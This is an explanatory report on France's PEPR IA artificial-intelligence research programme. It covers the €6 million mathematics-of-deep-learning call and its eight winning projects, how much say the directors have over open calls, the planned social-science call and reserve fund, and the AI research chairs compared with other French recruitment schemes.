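The directors planned PEPR IA's later funding, which consisted of open calls and chairs, for people outside the nine consortia. One call was for mathematicians who, in LISN's description, did not yet realise how useful their specialties could be to AI. Another was for researchers in the humanities and social sciences. Both calls also covered generative AI, which was still little known when the directors designed the programme.

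The national AI strategy had the same gap. According to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the state auditors, the government had not anticipated generative AI when it announced the strategy's second phase in 2021, and had to move money to it later. In some areas it did so fairly quickly. A €58 million call for shared generative AI resources, run by the public investment bank Bpifrance, went from announcement to first funding commitments in the year to June 2024. PEPR IA took longer. Its mathematics call came out in November 2024, and ANR listed the winners in December 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT.

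### The mathematics call

The call "Mathematics of deep learning" had a budget of €6 million. Projects could last 36 to 48 months and request €600,000 to €1 million each, according to a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre that reproduces the call's introduction. The budget could therefore pay for six to ten projects. Proposals had to address well-defined problems that the targeted projects did not already cover.

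The notice omits the eligibility rules, the deadline, the evaluation criteria and the evaluators' names. In August 2024 the directors planned for teams that combined mathematicians and AI researchers, but the final terms may not have required this. In the same month as the mathematics call, ANR published a call for NumPEx, a programme on supercomputer software, with a deadline of 1 April 2025. If applicants to the mathematics call had about as long, evaluation and approval took up most of the next eight months.

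In its August 2024 slides, CNRS called the planned call "Mathematics for generative AI" and gave it two themes, geometric approaches and the mathematical foundations of generative AI. The published title refers instead to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The new title left room for a wider range of work, because deep learning is used not only in generative models but also in systems that classify images or make predictions.

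ANR proposed eight projects for funding:

| Project | Subject | Leader | Coordinating institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Géné-Pi | Generative AI and mathematics | Claire Boyer | Université Paris-Saclay |
| MacLeOD | Machine learning on geometries and distributions | Rémi Flamary | École Polytechnique |
| MadLearning | Mathematics of deep learning, from theory to practice | François Malgouyres | Université de Toulouse |
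| MAGICALL | How the error of generative models varies with their parameters | Giulio Biroli | CNRS |
| PERSNET | Topological and statistical approaches to neural networks | Gilles Blanchard | Université Paris-Saclay |
| PRODIGE-AI | Probability, random matrices and geometry for generative AI | Amaury Habrard | Université Jean Monnet |
| TENSOR4ML | Tensor methods for machine learning | Konstantin Usevich | CNRS |
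| THEOREM | Theory for better generative models | Alain Oliviero-Durmus | École Polytechnique |

Judging by their titles, most of the winners would have suited the original plan. Four are explicitly about generative AI, and MacLeOD and PERSNET use geometry or the neighbouring field of topology. Only MadLearning and TENSOR4ML clearly needed the broader title to qualify.

ANR's list does not give the size of the grants. If the eight projects use the whole budget, they will receive €750,000 each on average, less than a sixth of the average for a targeted project. If each receives the minimum grant, the eight will cost €4.8 million in total, about as much as one average targeted project. The list also omits the number of applications, so the success rate cannot be calculated.

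Half of the eight projects have a coordinating institution on the Saclay plateau south of Paris, either Université Paris-Saclay or École Polytechnique. The known leaders of the targeted projects are more widely spread, perhaps because an open competition leaves less room for geographical balance. But universities and engineering schools coordinate six of the eight, and CEA and Inria coordinate none, so the call did put institutions other than the three lead institutes in charge.

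PRODIGE-AI is a good example of the kind of team the directors wanted. *PEPR PRODIGE-IA*, a page by the MALICE research team in Saint-Étienne, lists partners in Marseille, Nice, Rouen and Toulouse. The project will study how well generative models handle cases unlike their training data, how to make them more efficient and easier to explain, and how to generate structured objects such as graphs. It brings machine learning specialists together with mathematicians from fields far from everyday AI research, such as free probability and C*-algebras. It also draws on optimal transport, one of the main subjects of the targeted project PDE-AI, so the two teams have reason to talk and may need to avoid duplicating each other's work.

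Split equally among PRODIGE-AI's seven laboratories, an average grant would give each about €107,000 for the whole project. Each PDE-AI institution would get more than four times as much if that project received the average for targeted projects.

The Prime Minister seems to have approved PRODIGE-AI quickly, since Qarma, a partner team in Marseille, announced the project's acceptance on 5 January 2026 in *PEPR IA PRODIGE-AI has been accepted!* (2026). The project runs from 2026 to 2030.

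### How much say the directors have

There is no detailed public account of what PEPR IA's directors did after drafting the mathematics call. ANR's *Appel à projets Numérique pour l'Exascale* (2024), the text of the call for NumPEx, a separate and smaller PEPR, does describe the role of that programme's directors. NumPEx's three directors also come from CEA, CNRS and Inria.

The NumPEx directors draft the call's terms with ANR, present the call in a webinar and advise applicants on the scope of their projects and the choice of partners. ANR sets up a committee of international experts, which evaluates the applications alone after the directors remind it of the programme's aims. The directors then use the evaluation to propose which projects to fund and how much to give each. The sequence otherwise matches the one Prades and colleagues describe for PEPRs tied to national strategies, so PEPR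 IA's call probably followed it too.

Open calls select projects mainly for scientific excellence, and the directors whom Prades and colleagues interviewed disliked having so little say over whether the winners fitted the programme. The calls are supposed to let a programme adjust its course, but they are slow and involve heavy procedures. The evaluators saw a risk that calls would duplicate existing work or spread the money too thinly, and they found few ways for the winners and the targeted projects to learn from each other.

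The evidence for this is fairly thin. Only two of the eight programmes in the evaluation, quantum and digital agroecology, had any money for calls under contract by 2025. The complaint also comes from the people whose influence the procedure limits, though it could still be right.

One reason to limit the directors' influence is that they work for institutes whose own researchers can apply. If PEPR IA's directors advised applicants as the NumPEx directors do, they would also have been judging projects they had helped to shape. Researchers outside the first consortia would also find a call meant for them less attractive if the people who picked those consortia also picked the winners. None of PEPR IA's past or present directors, nor any of the five experts, leads one of the eight mathematics projects, though ANR's list does not name other team members.

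Directors can also protect the programme's coherence when they write the terms of a call. The NumPEx call requires every project to fit one of its themes and to work in synergy with the programme's five targeted projects, so the committee can reject a strong project that does not meet these conditions. In PEPR IA, the winners match the directors' early plan quite closely, even though a committee evaluated the proposals. PEPR IA's call also accounts for only 8% of the programme's budget, so the directors gave up little by leaving the evaluation to others.

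### The social-science call and the reserve for new directions

The second planned call had a budget of €2 million for teams combining social scientists and AI researchers. LISN says it aimed for cross-fertilisation between the two groups. CNRS's slides used a more practical working title, "Humanities and social sciences to accelerate the spread of AI". That title matches the government's aim of getting AI into companies and public administration, but it could put off researchers who want to study whether a given use of AI is a good idea.

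The subjects were broader than the title, covering the effects of generative models on work, ethics and fairness, the environment, law, business models, cybersecurity and geopolitics. If the grants had been the same size as in the mathematics call, €2 million would have paid for two or three projects across all seven subjects.

The mathematics call came out less than three months after CNRS presented these plans, but it is unclear what happened to the social-science call. CNRS's current programme page and PEPR IA's announcement of its June 2026 meeting do not mention it. They also omit the mathematics call, so this omission does not mean that the state dropped the social-science one.

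The same uncertainty applies to the €4 to 5 million that the directors had set aside for changes of direction in AI research. In 2024 they were considering two subjects. One was alternatives to the transformer, in particular state space models, which process a sequence by updating a compact internal state instead of comparing all its elements with each other. The other was the joint design of algorithms and hardware, which is close to what the targeted projects HOLIGRAIL and EMERGENCES already do. NumPEx has since included a related theme in its 2024 call, on software for training very large AI models of different architectures.

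A reserve of this kind is a sensible way to offset the rigidity of targeted projects. A year after CNRS presented its plan, Prades and colleagues recommended a similar scheme on a larger scale, in which each PEPR would put a percentage of its budget into a shared fund for emerging topics. Researchers would respond to a call for expressions of interest, ANR or a programme's original committee would assess the ideas, and the SGPI would make the final choice according to the government's priorities at the time. With PEPR IA's own reserve, the programme's directors would choose the subject instead.

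If the directors have not yet used the reserve, they are running out of time. The mathematics call took 13 months from publication to the list of winners. At that pace, a call published in January 2027 would produce winners in February 2028, and a three-year project would run into 2031, about two years after the programme officially ends.

### The attractiveness chairs

At the time of LISN's account, the directors were still drafting the first call for the chairs, which had a planned budget of about €12 million. By August 2024, recruitment was under way.

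The clearest later evidence of the call for chairs is a fellowship scheme at CEA-List, CEA's institute for digital systems. CEA-List's *CEA AI Rising Talents Grant* (2025) describes the scheme as part of PEPR IA and a complement to the programme's call for chairs. This suggests that the call went ahead, but neither CNRS's programme page nor the announcement of the 2026 meeting names any chair holders. CEA-List does not specify whether its fellowships are funded from the €12 million.

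CEA-List expected to fund three to five fellowships, each lasting three or four years. Candidates could apply from October 2025 to March 2026, and CEA-List planned to tell the winners by the end of June and recruit them in the second half of 2026. Junior researchers of any nationality were eligible, normally only if they had never worked at CEA. Senior researchers could not be French nationals, even if they also held another nationality. The scheme can therefore bring back junior French researchers from abroad but not senior ones, although LISN includes French researchers abroad among the people the chairs were meant for.

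Fit with the programme counts for much more here than in an open call. Candidates had to connect their proposal to PEPR IA's projects and to the strategy of a CEA team. A committee of scientists judged the proposals on scientific excellence and fit with the host team's research plans. This gives a lead institute the influence that directors miss in open calls, but it also means the newcomers will mostly strengthen existing lines of research.

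Several other schemes that recruit AI researchers from abroad are easy to confuse with PEPR IA's chairs. CNRS's *CHOOSE France* (2024) announces a programme also called "AI Rising Talents", which belongs to the national AI strategy. Inria's *Choose France For Science/AI Faculty/AI'm in France* (2025) describes chairs that Inria offers with 15 universities. MIAI's *Call for Research Fellow Chairs 2025* (2025) announces the Grenoble IA-cluster's own chairs. None of the three announcements mentions PEPR IA.

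| Scheme | Places | Main condition | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA AI Rising Talents (part of PEPR IA) | 3–5 | Normally no earlier post at CEA | 3 or 4 years of funding |
| CNRS AI Rising Talents | 2 | Early career, with international experience | Up to €1 million over 4 years |
| Inria and universities | – | Permanent post outside France | Permanent post and a 3-year research package |
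| MIAI research fellow chairs | 3–6 | Research career mostly outside France | – |

LISN compares PEPR IA's chairs to those of Choose France, the scheme that includes CNRS's posts. If each chair cost as much as the most expensive CNRS package, €12 million would pay for 12 chairs.

The schemes also compete with one another. In autumn 2025 a researcher abroad who wanted to work in Grenoble could apply to both CEA and MIAI, while Inria was offering permanent posts across France. The Cour des comptes found that high private-sector salaries already make it hard to attract researchers to academic careers in AI. A fellowship of three or four years does little to offset this, especially for someone who would have to give up a permanent job to take it.
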